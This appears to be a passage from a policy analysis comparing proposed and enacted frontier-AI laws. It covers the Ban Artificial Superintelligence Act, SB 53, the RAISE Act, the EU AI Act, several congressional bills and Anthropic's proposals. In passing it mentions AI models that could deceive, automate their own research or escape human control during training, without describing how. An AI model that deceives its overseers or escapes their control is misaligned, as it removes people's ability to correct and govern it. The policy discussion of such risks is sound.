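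A department could interpret the list narrowly, deciding that writing code is not the same as automating research, or that an occasional false statement does not show a capacity to deceive. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors also write in their summary that the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect some models to remain legal after changes. Even so, under the most natural reading, the bill would make many current frontier models illegal, including for customers who only possess one.

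On that reading, few models could be licensed. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would need a charter, but it would be illegal even with one if it could greatly speed up AI research. Developers would have to build large models that were poor at research, hacking and deception. Nobody has shown how to do this without also making the models much worse at ordinary programming and science, which need many of the same skills. The bill could therefore work as a blanket moratorium on both current and future systems, even though it appears to license current ones and ban only future ones.

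The sponsors could fix much of this by banning only models that meet the definition of superintelligence. For a model with a precursor characteristic, the developer would instead need a stronger safety case before using it. The list would still trigger closer review, but the department would have to make the difficult judgements about risk that it can avoid under the sponsors' outright ban.

### Penalties and prospects

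People who violated the Act could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

Severe penalties may deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that might treat fines as a cost of doing business. But they are much harder to defend when the offence is vague. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A Corvane engineer who honestly but wrongly believed that a model could not greatly accelerate research could be prosecuted for ignoring an obvious risk. Careful engineers, including those who work on safety, would be the most likely to leave the field. Under a clear compute limit, engineers would know before starting a run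 whether it was illegal.

Some supporters of regulation did not endorse the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar said some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the start of the domestic pause would not depend on them.

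Casar answered supporters of voluntary commitments by saying that no other industry lets companies choose their own tolerance for risk. This comparison supports government standards more than it supports a ban on existing products, since aviation and nuclear regulators normally let companies operate once they meet the standard.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. President Trump continued to describe AI as a race the United States had to win.

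Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Reason, Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The existing Act would be a poor template for that bill because it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

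### Disclosure, assessment and permission

Laws and bills on frontier AI differ in how much they require of developers. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish what it does about risk, assessment rules require someone to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and permission rules require the developer to wait for an official's approval.

| Measure | Main demand | Can officials stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
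|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | No | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assessment by the developer | Yes, by later order | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment and outside audits | Yes, in the revised version | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Permission before release | Yes | Not law |
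| SAFE AI Act | Assessment by government evaluators | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permission, below a permanent ban | Yes | Not law |
| UK superintelligence bill | Permanent ban | Yes, through the ban | Not law |

SB 53 applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and publish information about each new frontier model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. This last duty covers the period before release, which release rules miss, but the state cannot refuse permission after reading a summary.

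SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic has recently been spending on chips and data centres every 13 minutes. The law probably works more through publicity and the threat of lawsuits than through its fines.

New York's legislature came closer to requiring a safety test in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill much closer to California's law. Even the original version did not require an assessor to approve a model before release. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have gone to court if it disagreed.

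In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune. Independent review can reveal a weak safety argument, but it becomes a safety-case requirement only if the developer must stop after a bad review.

The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if it judges that the model meets them. It must explain that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to companies that do not sign.

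Corvane could release its model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report. The European Commission can later order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The EU system therefore resembles a safety-case requirement in which the developer assesses the model first and the regulator can overrule it afterwards. That may work for harms that build up gradually, but it offers much less protection against a model that escapes during training.

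### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as a bill about transparency and auditing. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed in July with Democratic support. Large developers would have to publish documents describing each model, maintain a plan for managing risk, hire independent auditors, report incidents and keep assessing catastrophic risk. Smaller developers would have fewer duties. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state laws.

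An earlier proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had some of the same features. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, shows that the act would have formally established a federal centre for AI standards in the Commerce Department and defined a category of independent organisations to verify developers' work. The draft also defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which any serious safety test needs.

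None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By December the main proposals had become stronger. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

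The MONITOR Act is the closest to a safety-case requirement, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a power to block models, as in the revised FRONTIER Act, a developer can go ahead unless the regulator objects. If the regulator is short of staff and does not reply, the developer can release its model, whereas under an approval rule it would have to wait. An approval rule therefore protects the public better when the regulator is weak, but it burdens developers more. Trahan's bill also sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to measure a model against.

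The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so the draft combines safety assessment with a limited form of pause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI takes the same amount of time to progress from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts, so Congress would have to act well before that period began.

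Lawmakers in Britain have also taken up the idea of a permanent ban. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September that bills in both countries sought to ban superintelligence for fear that powerful systems would escape human control. The British bill is unlikely to become law soon without the government's support. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

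### Anthropic's legislative proposals

Anthropic has published two sets of proposals, and the later one would cover more of the development process. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes giving the US government the legal power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would also have to publish regular risk reports, hire at least one independent evaluator to review them publicly, and protect their models from theft. Civil penalties would depend on a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

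These rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The size test would exempt the start-up with a $12 million training run, which the Sanders and Casar pause would stop. It would also exempt a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

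The June framework lists automated AI research as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its main power applies to deployment, but a company can automate its own research without releasing anything. Anthropic acknowledged that plans for handling automated research and loss of control were less developed than those for biology and cyberattacks.

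Five months later, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles. Three would give the government and the public more information about the risk by requiring developers to assess it, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two address the speed of development directly, by setting limits so that AI does not entirely take over its own improvement, and by pacing frontier AI as a whole. One limit that Amodei favours would make a company wait at least 60 days before using a new model to improve later ones, a much shorter version of the nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project suggests. Both this limit and the blocking power that Amodei wants for the government would apply to research inside a company, filling a gap in the June framework.

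The result is closer to a safety-case requirement with a minimum delay than to a moratorium. Corvane could keep training while assessors examined its models, unless the government stopped a particular project. It would have to observe the waiting period even with an excellent safety case. The waiting period is a small blanket rule in a system that otherwise depends on evidence, and it gives some protection when the assessors are wrong.

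Amodei's proposals are not law, but parts of them have some official support. The November essay notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators and delayed training its next model.

Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he believes companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. This is a conditional pause with no stated test, and the company itself would decide whether the condition had been met. A statute could specify the evidence that would trigger such a pause and give the decision to an outside assessor.
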